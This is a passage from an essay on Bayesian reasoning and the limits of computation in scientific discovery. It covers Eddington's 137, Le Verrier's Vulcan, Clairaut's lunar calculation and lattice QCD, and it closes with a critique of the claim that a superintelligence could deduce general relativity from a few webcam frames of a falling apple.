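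Good's method is only as reliable as his ranking, and he called the scores "suggestive" of the odds. Lenz's formula, the only one of these with a positive score, is also wrong, missing the measured value by about 900 times the uncertainty. Good also assessed a newer formula of his own, which used 136, 720 and an adjusted fine-structure constant to give the difference between the neutron and proton masses. He gave it a cautious prior of between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,800. The measurements gave a Bayes factor of 83,000, so he ended with odds of between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in favour. Later measurements differ from the formula by more than ten times their uncertainty.

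These mistakes are much milder than Eddington's. Odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a formula leave a 9 per cent chance that it is wrong, and Good published his reasoning so that readers could substitute their own estimates.

### Mercury and the price of flexibility

According to Good, Eddington's explanations would have been far more convincing if he had produced them before he knew the measured values. This objection could also apply to Einstein, since astronomers had known about Mercury's extra shift for more than fifty years. Some philosophers have argued that Bayesians cannot count a known fact as evidence, because its probability is already 100 per cent. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) answers that a Bayesian should compare how probable a fact is under each theory, whether the fact is old or new.

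Knowing the answer in advance matters when it helps a theorist choose the formula. Einstein had rejected earlier equations that gave 18 arcseconds per century for the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but choosing between two or three theories takes only one or two bits of information. The final equations contained nothing he could adjust to fit Mercury.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, calculated how strongly Mercury's orbit favoured general relativity for a Bayesian in the early 1920s. They took the measurement from an opponent of Einstein, the Columbia astronomer Charles Lane Poor, who put the unexplained shift in the orbit at 41.6 arcseconds per century, with a standard deviation of 2.0. General relativity predicted 42.9.

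The rival was Newton's theory with an adjustable extra term, which could represent an unseen planet, a ring of matter around the Sun, a slight flattening of the Sun, or a small change to the inverse square law. Jefferys and Berger gave the extra shift a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds. They chose that width because anything that shifted Mercury's orbit by 100 arcseconds or more would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice.

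| | General relativity | Newton with an adjustable term |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted extra shift, in arcseconds per century | 42.9 | 0, with a standard deviation of 50 |
| Probability per arcsecond at the measured 41.6 | 0.16 | 0.0056 |

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the unrounded probabilities, which is 28.6 in favour of general relativity, or nearly five bits.

If an astronomer sets the adjustable theory's extra term to exactly 41.6, the theory gives the measurement a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.16 under Einstein's theory. But that choice uses the measurement it is supposed to explain. A Bayesian averages over all the values the term might have had, and most of them are far from 41.6. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the automatic penalty for flexibility to this averaging, where other methods pick the best value. Here, averaging lowers the adjustable theory's probability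 for the measurement by a factor of about 35.

The choice of 50 arcseconds looks arbitrary, and a standard deviation of 500 would instead give a Bayes factor of about 200. Bayes factors are controversial partly for this reason, and *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) notes that Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin generally advise against using them to select models. But no choice of standard deviation can bring the Bayes factor here below 27.76. Jefferys and Berger also found that it stays above about 15 for any prior that is symmetric around zero and gives larger shifts lower probabilities.

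Even so, five bits would not have convinced everyone. An astronomer who began by thinking some version of Newton's theory was 100 times more probable than Einstein's would still have thought it about 3.5 times more probable afterwards. In 1859 astronomers could not have made this comparison, because nobody had a theory like Einstein's.

### Why a careful Bayesian would have looked for Vulcan

Urbain Le Verrier, the astronomer who discovered Mercury's extra shift, had earlier explained why Uranus also strayed from its predicted path. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position.

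The penalty for flexibility had not stood in Neptune's way. An unseen planet is an adjustable term, since its mass and orbit are unknown, but a good enough match can pay for that. Costa gives a Bayes factor for a new planet against pure measurement error:

Bayes factor = e^(½ × z² × λ/(1 + λ)) / √(1 + λ)

Here z is the planet's apparent effect divided by its measurement error, and λ is the square of the ratio of the width of the prior range of effects to that error. Suppose the apparent effect is five times the error and the prior range is ten times as wide as the error. The penalty divides the odds for the planet by about 10, but the match multiplies them by about 240,000, so the planet is still favoured by about 24,000 to 1.

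When Le Verrier announced in 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted by an unexplained 38 arcseconds per century (later astronomers corrected this to 43), an unseen mass was the obvious explanation. *Bayes in the sky* (2008) points out that Neptune's discovery should have strengthened belief in Newton's theory. It adds that "Newton's theory is false" is not a usable rival, because it gives no particular probability to any observation. A Bayesian therefore needs a specific alternative. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law slightly from 2, but this proposal was as adjustable as an unseen planet and had no earlier success.

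Le Verrier saw the main difficulty himself. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, he calculated that a single planet about halfway between Mercury and the Sun would need roughly Mercury's mass, and he doubted that astronomers could have missed such an object during total eclipses. He therefore preferred a group of small asteroids.

His judgement slipped a few months later. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, reported seeing a small round spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him for an hour, believed him, and worked out an orbit within a week. Astronomers soon called the planet Vulcan. But PBS notes that the planet might have been as small as one-twentieth of Mercury's diameter. At the same density, that would give it one eight-thousandth of Mercury's mass, far too little to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit. Observers in Australia and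 India watched for a predicted crossing in the spring of 1860 and saw nothing. Le Verrier believed in Vulcan until he died in 1877.

A more careful reasoner would have given up on unseen matter slowly. Suppose that an astronomer in late 1859 gave unseen matter a probability of 90 per cent, an error in the data or calculations 5 per cent, and a new law of gravity 5 per cent. Astronomers then looked for a planet near the Sun at the eclipses of 1860, 1868, 1869 and 1878. One observer thought he had found it in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sighting. If we treat all the unseen matter as a planet that had an even chance of being seen at each eclipse, the probability of missing it all four times was 1/16. The probability of unseen matter then falls from 90 to 36 per cent, and the other two explanations rise to 32 per cent each. After nineteen years the astronomer would still have thought the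 wrong explanation slightly more probable than either alternative.

A ring of small bodies would have been harder to rule out, so Poor could still defend one in 1921. Jeffreys replied the same year that there was not enough matter near the Sun.

The failed searches count heavily against Vulcan once general relativity is available as an alternative. Costa uses a more precise measurement than Jefferys and Berger did, with an error of 0.5 arcseconds, and a narrower prior for Vulcan's effect, with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds. Before he counts the searches, Einstein's theory makes the observed shift about 400 times more probable than the Vulcan hypothesis does. Counting them raises this ratio to more than 10¹⁷. The second figure is fragile because it assumes that the searches limited any planet's effect to about 5 arcseconds and that large departures from this limit follow a bell curve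 exactly. Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, calls the failure to find Vulcan the first step in the overthrow of Newtonian dynamics, but astronomers could not have recognised it as one, or made Costa's comparison, before Einstein's theory appeared in 1915.

### What better method would have changed

Descartes had the most to gain from a better method. A few hours spent colliding balls of different sizes would have convinced anyone less than certain of his fourth rule of collision that it was wrong. He might not have found the correct theory himself, but Huygens soon did, mainly from principles that Galileo had already published. Descartes's case therefore gives almost no support to the third premise of the historical argument, that reasoners fail because they have too few observations.

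As a Bayesian, Kant would have kept Euclid's geometry but been less sure of it. The measurements of his day could not have led anyone to prefer curved space, so the third premise has some force here, but his unjustified certainty was still a failure of method.

As a Bayesian, Eddington would have thought it unlikely that the inverse fine-structure constant was exactly 137, and he would have dropped the idea when measurements moved away from a whole number. This could have saved him much of the fifteen years he spent on the physical constants, but he would still not have found the right formula, because nobody has yet derived 137.036 from more basic principles.

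A Bayesian Le Verrier would have doubted Lescarbault's planet and kept searching for some other unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. The evidence available in 1859 would have justified this, but it would not have brought him any closer to general relativity, which nobody had yet thought of.

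## Would more computing power have been enough?

In 1859 astronomers had no theory that explained Mercury's orbit, and faster calculation might not have given them one. Physicists use computation both to work out what a known theory predicts and to find new theories. A lack of computing power has often delayed predictions, sometimes for decades. Whether it also explains failures to find theories depends on how many possible theories there are to search and whether a reasoner can skip most of them.

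### The Moon and the neglected terms

A Bayesian can compare two theories only after calculating how probable each makes the data. In the 1740s nobody could do this properly for Newton's theory and the Moon. The Moon's apogee, the point of its orbit farthest from the Earth, circles the Earth about once every nine years. The Sun's pull causes this motion, but mathematicians could only approximate the paths of three bodies that attract one another. Newton had accounted for about half of the motion.

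On 15 November 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut told a public meeting of the Academy of Sciences in Paris that Newton's law needed changing. According to Bodenmann (2010), in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, he had repeated the calculation many times and always found a period of 18 years. He proposed adding a term that weakens faster with distance than Newton's inverse-square force does. It would affect the Moon, which is close to the Earth, but almost vanish between the Earth and the Sun. (Bodenmann describes the term as an inverse cube, while MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, gives an inverse fourth power.)

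Leonhard Euler and Jean le Rond d'Alembert, two of the best mathematicians in Europe, had also found only half the motion. Euler agreed that Newton's law seemed to fail for the Moon, but objected that Clairaut's term would be too large for Mercury, which is close to the Sun. D'Alembert suggested that a magnetic force also acted on the Moon. The naturalist Buffon defended the inverse-square law on metaphysical grounds and turned out to be right about the Moon, but he contributed nothing to the calculation that showed it.

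Clairaut withdrew his proposal on 17 May 1749, after discovering that some terms he had neglected as too small were important. If m is the length of the Moon's month divided by the length of the year, about 0.0748, and the orbit is nearly circular, then the apogee advances in each month by this fraction of a full circle:

¾m² + (225/32)m³ + (4,071/128)m⁴ + (265,493/2,048)m⁵ + …

Stopping after the first term leaves out later terms that together are just as large. The powers of m shrink quickly, but their coefficients grow.

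| Terms included | Predicted period of the apogee |
|---|---|
| One | 17.8 years |
| Two | 10.5 years |
| Three | 9.2 years |
| Four | 8.9 years |
| Observed | 8.85 years |

Adding further terms brings the prediction slightly below the observed period. *Historical note*, part of an online treatment of the Moon's motion, attributes most of the remaining difference to small effects that the series leaves out.

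A Bayesian who trusted the calculations of 1747 would have wrongly lowered the probability of Newton's law, when the error was in the prediction calculated from it. Three eminent mathematicians agreed on the result, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because none of them had carried the approximation far enough. Today a laptop could calculate the motion of the three bodies in small steps and get the right answer within seconds, without new observations or a new idea about gravity.

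A fuller calculation can also reveal a discrepancy. In 1787 Laplace seemed to have explained why the Moon was gradually speeding up, using only gravity. In 1853 John Couch Adams took the calculation further and found that Laplace's explanation accounted for only about half of the effect. The rest is mostly an illusion caused by the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation and so lengthen the day, which astronomers were using as their clock.

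### Thirty-five years to weigh a proton

The proton's mass took much longer to calculate. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by the strong force, and physicists had the theory of this force, quantum chromodynamics, by about 1973. About 95 per cent of a proton's mass comes from the energy of the quarks and the gluons that bind them, rather than from the quarks' own masses.

Physicists often start from a simple case and add small corrections, as Clairaut did, but inside a proton the strong force is too strong for this to work. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. Physicists calculate on grids with different spacings and then estimate the result for a spacing of zero.

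A European collaboration completed such a calculation in 2008, with all the main sources of error under control (Dürr, Fodor and colleagues, 2009, *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*). They used supercomputers and three grid spacings. Simulating quarks as light as the real ones was still too demanding, so they used heavier ones and extrapolated. The theory needed three measured inputs: the strength of the force, the mass of the light quarks and the mass of the strange quark. The calculated average mass of the proton and neutron was 0.936 GeV (the energy unit particle physicists use for mass), with an uncertainty of about 3.5 per cent, compared with a measured value of 0.939 GeV.

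Faster computers alone would not have been enough. *Lattice QCD at the physical point* (Fodor, 2010) credits decades of work on theory and algorithms, as well as hardware, for similar calculations of the quark masses. For almost twenty years, physicists had calculated particle masses with a simplified version of the theory. It left out the part that needed the most computation, and its results were wrong by about 10 per cent.

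Unlimited computing power would have done little to help Eddington calculate the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, because he had the wrong theory. Nobody in his lifetime knew about quarks. Even the 2008 calculation needed measured inputs and did not predict the electron's mass.

### Could Galileo have found universal gravitation?

Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, argues that Galileo could have found it 76 years earlier with what he already knew. The route starts from Newton's thought experiment of a cannon firing horizontally from a high mountain. A faster ball lands farther away, and at a certain speed the ground curves away as fast as the ball falls, so the ball circles the Earth.

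Galileo knew how falling bodies accelerate and that projectiles follow parabolas. By comparing a parabola with a circle, he could have found the speed a ball needs for an orbit of radius R, where g is the acceleration of a falling body:

speed = √(g × R)

Near the Earth's surface, this formula gives about 8 kilometres per second. For the Moon it gives about 60 if g is the same there, but the Moon moves at only about 1. For the formula to work, falling bodies at the Moon's distance must accelerate about 1/3,600 as fast as they do at the Earth's surface. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the surface is, and 60² is 3,600. This suggests gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

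Galileo could then have tested the idea on the moons of Jupiter, which he discovered in 1610, and on the planets. If the inverse-square law holds, R³/T² should be the same for everything orbiting the same body, where T is the time one orbit takes. This ratio would differ between the Earth, Jupiter and the Sun, and Gorelik thinks Galileo would have guessed that it depends on how much matter the central body contains. None of this requires calculus, Kepler's laws or Newton's concept of force.

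One step works less well than Gorelik suggests. He says astronomical data of the time would have made this value about 300,000 times larger for the Sun than for the Earth. But Galileo put the Sun only about 1,200 Earth radii away, roughly a twentieth of the true distance. Because the distance is cubed, he would have found a ratio of about 45. The error does not affect the comparison among Jupiter's moons or among the planets, since it changes all the distances in a set by the same factor. So the main inference still holds, although Galileo's estimates of the amounts of matter would have been badly wrong.

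Historians mainly dispute whether Newton had the idea of universal gravity in 1666 after seeing an apple fall, as he claimed in old age. I. Bernard Cohen thought Newton might have invented the story to win arguments about priority, and D. T. Whiteside found nothing in Newton's papers to support it. Two of Newton's biographers, Richard Westfall and Sergei Vavilov, believed it. *How a falling apple could have helped Newton discover universal gravity* (2024) presents the route from Galileo's knowledge to universal gravity as a way to resolve this disagreement. If Galileo could have taken this route, Newton certainly could have. That makes Newton's account more credible, but it is not evidence that he took the route in 1666.

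Gorelik suggests that Galileo missed the discovery because he devoted himself to defending the Copernican system. Galileo also rejected the idea of attraction between distant bodies, and called Kepler's belief that the Moon causes the tides childish. Gorelik concedes that the route may look easy only to people who learned about gravity and satellites at school. Someone without that hindsight could have decided at any of several points that the Moon follows its own rules.

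Galileo could have done the arithmetic in an afternoon, but he lacked the idea. A search can sometimes produce an idea. Suppose the route to the law of gravity has six steps, and a reasoner without hindsight sees ten sensible options at each one. That makes a million routes, which is too many for one person to explore but easy for a computer that can check where each leads. If so, the failure to discover the law in 1611 is weak evidence that a machine would have failed, because the data were sufficient.

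### Theories that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford observes that scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if the true theory is among those they consider. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported well and that their successors accepted. Physicists after Newton, for example, took more than two centuries to think of general relativity. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, and he calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

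Solomonoff's ideal reasoner mostly escapes the problem of unconceived alternatives, since it gives weight to every hypothesis that a computer can run. Stanford's evidence is also about human theorists. A machine that generates hypotheses mechanically could reach ideas that people find absurd, as Galileo found the idea of attraction.

But the problem returns for any machine with a time limit. Suppose it has tried every program of up to 60 bits. There are slightly more programs of exactly 61 bits than all of those combined. The machine should therefore keep some probability for theories it hasn't tried. However, the hypothesis that one of those theories is true makes no definite prediction, just as the hypothesis that Newton's theory is false makes none.

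Listing a theory is also much less than understanding it. General relativity would be one string of bits among a vast number on the list, and the machine would have to run that string as a program to learn what the theory predicts. Working out a prediction can take a long time even when physicists already believe the theory, as the calculation of the proton's mass shows.

### The cost of trying every program

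There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the search. The table is based on a machine that can test 10¹⁸ programs per second. The fastest supercomputers perform about that many arithmetic operations per second, and testing a program takes far more than one operation.

| Length of program | Number of programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | a thousandth of a second |
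| 80 bits | 10²⁴ | two weeks |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 10³⁶ | 42 billion years |
| 500 bits | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10¹²⁵ years |

Better hardware helps little. A machine a million times faster could search programs only 20 bits longer in the same time. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, which needs about the square root of the usual number of trials, would still need around 10⁷⁵ trials to find a 500-bit program. The estimated 500 bits for the laws of physics are therefore far too many for a blind search, even though they are few compared with the millions of bits in a video.

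The table also assumes that every test ends, but some programs run forever, which makes Solomonoff induction uncomputable. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that avoids getting stuck by alternating among all programs and giving shorter ones more time. It finds a program of n bits that needs t steps in roughly 2ⁿ × t steps, provided that the machine can recognise the right answer. The search is therefore possible in principle, but the number of steps still doubles with each extra bit of program length.

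Trying every program is an inefficient way to search, though. If a 500-bit theory consists of ten 50-bit parts, and the data can confirm each part separately, ten searches would take about a hundredth of a second, compared with 10¹²⁵ years for finding all the parts at once. Physicists have sometimes found theories in parts like this. Galileo's law of fall and Kepler's laws of planetary motion were each useful before Newton explained both.

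The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) makes a similar point about computer programs in general. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt had doubted that anyone could find a superintelligent program among the enormous number of possible ones. He accepted that some methods might be better than exhaustive search, but did not expect them to be good enough. Häggström replies that the size of the space of possible programs is decisive only if the space has no structure, and that without structure people could not write useful programs.

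The laws of nature may not divide into parts that can be checked separately. Einstein had the right field equations in his notebook by early 1913 but abandoned them because they seemed to fail. They seemed to work only after he changed his mind about other parts of the theory. A search that rewards partial success can likewise discard a correct part of a theory because other parts are still wrong.

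### A proof that finding laws can be hard

*Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf, 2010) proves that for some systems the search is difficult even with excellent data. The paper considers systems with a finite number of states that change according to a fixed law, such as a molecule that jumps at random between several shapes. For each starting state, an experimenter measures how probable each state is after a certain time. These probabilities form a table called a snapshot. The task is to find a law of continuous change that would produce the snapshot, or to show that there is none.

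The difficulty is like working out from two photographs how far a clock's only hand has turned. If the hand appears a quarter turn further on in the second photograph, it may have made a quarter turn, or one and a quarter, or two and a quarter. A complicated system can contain many such rotations, each with an unknown number of complete turns. Most combinations give an impossible law, such as one with negative probabilities. With 50 rotations and only two possibilities for each, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to check.

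Cubitt and his co-authors showed that this problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case efficiently could also be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. The result applies to classical and quantum systems and allows for small measurement errors.

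The theorem would apply to a superintelligence too. If most computer scientists are right, no machine can have a fast method guaranteed to find the law behind every possible set of snapshots. In one respect the problem is easier than the one Einstein faced, since the experimenter knows the general form of the law and only has to fill in the numbers.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. It does not show that typical cases are hard, or that the laws of our universe are among the hard ones. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet good algorithms find the exact answer for many large maps. Cubitt and colleagues note that their method works in practice for small systems, including those in many quantum experiments. Their hardness result applies both to fundamental theories, where other considerations may simplify the equations, and to the approximate equations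 that describe most experiments. Even so, they say that the systems physicists encounter are usually much easier to analyse than the general case, and they ask whether some physical principle explains this.

More frequent measurements can also help. With a photograph of the clock every few minutes, nobody would have to guess how many turns the hand had made. The paper shows that hard cases exist for any number of snapshots, but they involve systems that change a lot between snapshots. An experimenter who knows how fast a system can change may be able to avoid these cases.

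### Shortcuts, and the failures they could repair

A real machine therefore cannot test theories one by one, and must learn from earlier problems which ones are worth trying. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes human expertise similarly. Experts recognise a familiar kind of situation and see at once what to do, while novices have to work through the options. He adds that theorem-proving programs can often identify which steps are valid "but not which steps are worth taking", and that learned pattern recognition might help them choose.

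Some writers argue that greater intelligence soon stops helping, because considering more possibilities takes exponentially more resources. Sotala answers that this does not show humans are close to the limit. That seems right, but shortcuts that avoid checking every possibility depend on new problems resembling old ones. A machine that had learned from eighteenth-century physics might be excellent at finding new forces between bodies and very slow to suggest that space is curved. Stanford's problem would then apply to the machine because of its training, even if its programming language could express every theory.

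More computation would have fully corrected Clairaut's error and shortened Einstein's detour. With a modern algebra program, Einstein could have found in 1913 that the *Entwurf* equations failed for a rotating observer, which he did not discover until September 1915. He might still have kept the equations for a while, as he did when they gave the wrong figure for the precession of Mercury's orbit.

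More computing power would have done little for Descartes, who needed only to take seriously what happens when a small ball hits a larger one. It wouldn't have corrected Kant's mistake about geometry either, because no calculation could have made the surveys of 1781 more precise. Eddington might have done worse with a computer, because it would have found him many more formulas that matched 137 by luck.

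Mercury is the hardest case to judge. Le Verrier's calculation was good enough to reveal a real discrepancy in its orbit, so astronomers needed a better theory. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces of any number of dimensions in 1854, and a sufficiently powerful search could have applied them to gravity. But a blind search could not have got that far, and a machine that had learned from the discovery of Neptune would probably have started by looking for another planet.

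## What can a few observations not settle for any reasoner?

A faster search for theories helps only if the data can separate the right theory from the others the search finds. The computational physicist titotal, who answered Yudkowsky's apple passage in April 2023, argues that a webcam video cannot do this for theories of gravity. The analysis, debated on LessWrong as *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, reads the passage as a claim about what the machine would believe. On that reading, three frames of the apple would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would seriously consider Einstein's theory, but much of the physics matters for that claim too.

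### The pull between two apples

titotal allows the machine to work out a good deal. It can decode the image files, notice the same red patch in two frames, and see that points near the middle of the patch have moved further than points near its edge. A solid object turning in three dimensions would explain this. A third frame reveals acceleration. After that each new frame adds less, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

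But the video does not show that masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg with their centres half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

force = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by each apple's mass, 0.1 kg, gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post has 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because titotal left out this division. In ten seconds each apple would move about the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms instead of one, and in empty space the two would meet after little more than a day instead of five. The conclusion still holds, since a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity pulls on it.

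Averaging over a vast number of videos would remove the effect of wind only if the wind were random. Two neighbouring apples change the flow of air between them, which might draw them together very slightly every time. A machine with no information about air could not separate this pull from gravity.

The post argues that two apples falling side by side count against Newton's law of gravitation, because they don't visibly approach each other. That is right for a machine that expects any attraction to be strong enough to see. If the machine also allows for very weak forces, the apples are only slight evidence against the law.

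### Other reasons for an apple to fall

The video does show a downward acceleration, but many things could cause one. Here are five explanations that titotal discusses, each with an observation that would help to identify it:

| Explanation | What else we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| A huge unseen mass attracts the apple | Plumb lines a kilometre apart lean towards each other by about 32 arcseconds |
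| The camera is in a spaceship that is speeding up | Plumb lines hang exactly parallel |
| The ground pulls every object with the same force | Heavy objects accelerate less than light ones |
| The ground attracts some hidden property, like electric charge | Different materials fall at different rates |
| Objects speed up naturally unless something stops them | Dropped objects accelerate without anything pulling on them |

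All five are consistent with the same three frames, and so are laws in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, or hardly at all. Over a fall of two centimetres, the Earth's pull grows by about 7 parts in a billion under an inverse-square law and about 10 parts in a billion under an inverse-cube law, and no webcam could detect either increase.

The spaceship and the natural acceleration are awkward examples for a critic, though. Einstein's principle of equivalence came from comparing gravity with an accelerating room, and in general relativity no force acts on a falling apple until the ground pushes on it. A machine that seriously considered these rival explanations would already have two of the ideas that led Einstein to his theory. He had them by 1907, but still needed eight years and a great deal of other physics to complete it.

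titotal then reveals that the pictures in the post are fakes. The apple comes from a computer animation and the grass from a project in the graphics program Blender, and neither program contains Newton's law or Einstein's. A machine that confidently inferred either theory as the cause of what it saw would have been wrong. And if it suspected that it was inside a simulation, it should expect the programmers to have used the cheapest rule that makes apples fall.

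Some readers objected that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples, which need chemistry and so quantum mechanics, and that a simulated apple is more complicated than the laws of physics. Somebody also had to make the animation, presumably in a world with real apples, so the picture carries some information about that world. But an animator only needs to know how apples fall, not why. Because the frames could be faked, they could not justify believing general relativity, but this does not show that a machine would be foolish to consider it.

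### How large is the relativistic signal?

Three frames at 30 per second span a fifteenth of a second. An apple that starts to fall at the first frame drops ½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² metres, or 2.2 centimetres, by the third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by a fraction of at most about

GM / (Rc²) = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The apple's final position therefore shifts by no more than 0.022 × 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, the shift is about one part in 65 million of a pixel.

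Averaging n independent measurements reduces random error by a factor of √n. To bring an error of one pixel down to the size of the signal would take

(10⁻³ / 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ measurements

A camera that filmed ten drops a second would need more than ten million years.

Even a perfect camera would not be enough, because the machine has to learn the local strength of gravity from the same apple. Raising the whole scene by about two millimetres would weaken gravity enough to change the fall by as much as the relativistic correction could. Newton's theory with a very slightly different strength of gravity would therefore fit as well as Einstein's, except for a remaining difference about a hundred million times smaller than that correction.

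Astronomers distinguished general relativity from Newtonian gravity using Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. Stars behind the apple in a webcam video would hardly help. The Sun shifts the apparent position of a star 90 degrees away from it by about 0.004 arcseconds, while one pixel of a typical webcam covers more than 300 arcseconds.

### Getting there by another route

Yudkowsky never said the machine would detect this signal. In another essay of May 2008, *Changing the Definition of Science*, on the site Read the Sequences, he sketched a route to general relativity that depends on dissatisfaction with Newton's theory. The machine sees that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It then notices that these laws involve action at a distance, looks for a theory in which influences pass from each place to the next,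 and tries out a maximum speed. This leads it to general relativity, as a theory that "might be worth testing".

People have reasoned like this without new data. Newton himself, in a 1693 letter, called it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space. Leibniz objected to Newton's absolute space because the whole universe could sit a metre to the left without anyone noticing. A commenter in the *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* thread put this objection in Bayesian terms, arguing that a theory with absolute positions needs extra information to state where everything is, and that this information doesn't help predict anything. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's machine differs from such critics only in degree.

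However, a preference for local action can lead to theories other than Einstein's. Descartes shared it and explained gravity by whirlpools of fine matter that push bodies towards the Earth. Adding a speed limit narrows the choice but still leaves rivals. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that is local, obeys special relativity, makes all bodies fall alike and is mathematically simpler than Einstein's. Three frames of an apple cannot count against this theory. It fails on other observations, because it predicts no bending of starlight and shifts Mercury's orbit by about 7 arcseconds per century in the wrong direction.

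Another commenter suggested that a machine that had already worked out quantum field theory would find general relativity more natural than Newton's law. In quantum field theory, particles carry forces, and if the particle that carries gravity has no mass and has spin 2, weak gravity has to look like Einstein's. This is a strong argument if the machine already has quantum field theory, but the theory would be hard to work out from webcam footage of an apple.

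Yudkowsky's route therefore makes it believable that the machine would seriously consider general relativity, provided that it also considers Nordström's theory and any other theory that passes the same tests of elegance. The route does not support the claim about believing general relativity. It also uses very little of the video, since the machine needs the apple only to learn that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, and gets everything else from mathematics and its preference for elegant theories.

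Light carries more information than the fall does. The shadow on an apple shows where the light comes from, the blur at the shadow's edge shows how large the source appears, and drops of water bend the light that passes through them. If the camera stored raw readings, even the noise might be useful, because light that arrives in separate lumps produces a characteristic graininess. From there one can imagine reasoning through electromagnetism to special relativity, as physicists did.

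A webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and countless mixtures of wavelengths give the same three. titotal accepts that a spectrograph, which spreads light out by wavelength, might let the machine guess that light comes in quanta, but hardly the rest of quantum mechanics. To work out electromagnetism, the machine would also need to observe magnets and charges. The colours and shadows in the webcam's images could therefore support some optics, and perhaps suggest a few deeper theories as candidates, but they give the machine little more reason to believe any theory of gravity.

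The unseen Earth is easier to infer. titotal argues that Ockham's razor counts against Newton's explanation because it requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. But any sensible machine would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, and a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's penalises only length of description, not size; "10²⁵" is short. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess, because anything that spreads out evenly from a point is spread over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. titotal grants that such a law is worth considering but asks where the evidence is that the force varies with distance at all. Inferring an unseen Earth thus makes Newton's theory a reasonable candidate, but it doesn't favour Einstein's over Newton's, since both theories need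 the same planet.

### Questions that more data would settle, and questions that none would

A commenter on Overcoming Bias once doubted that an AI could work out human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many alien species could equally well have filmed one. A picture of the person holding the camera might help narrow the possibilities.

Three frames of video cannot settle the choice between Newton and Einstein, but a different sort of data can, so the underdetermination is temporary. How long it lasts depends on instruments, money and luck.

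Some disagreements in quantum mechanics look permanent. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. Hugh Everett's 1957 proposal, now called the many-worlds interpretation, keeps only the wave, and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. On the usual assumptions, the two theories give every experimental result the same probability, so the Bayes factor between them is always 1. Yudkowsky prefers many worlds because he considers it simpler. A superintelligence might agree with him, but it would be relying on its prior, and it could not find out by experiment whether it was right.

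*Changing the Definition of Science* opens with the cosmologist Max Tegmark's defence of unobservable universes. He says that they follow from theories we can test, so we should accept or reject them along with those theories. This is a fair answer to the objection that we can't learn anything scientifically about what we can't observe, but it doesn't help us choose between Everett's and Bohm's theories, which pass the same tests.

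It can take a very good reasoner to tell which kind of underdetermination a question involves. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics leaves something out of its description of particles, and for decades most physicists treated the dispute as philosophy. In 1964 John Bell proved that if particles carried hidden instructions and nothing influenced them from a distance, certain measurements would agree less often than quantum mechanics predicts. Experimenters began testing this in 1972, and the results matched the predictions of quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory survived Bell's proof because in it distant particles do influence each other. Bell needed no new data to see that the question had an answer. A superintelligence might find many more cases like his, which is probably the best reason not to be very confident in any list of permanently unanswerable questions.

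### Watching and intervening

Some questions about causes may remain open even after many observations. Suppose a machine watches recordings of a control panel with a red light and a green light. Each is on half the time, and they match in 80 per cent of frames. The red light may control the green one, or the reverse. Any given frame is equally probable under both hypotheses, so if the frames are independent, even a million of them provide no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

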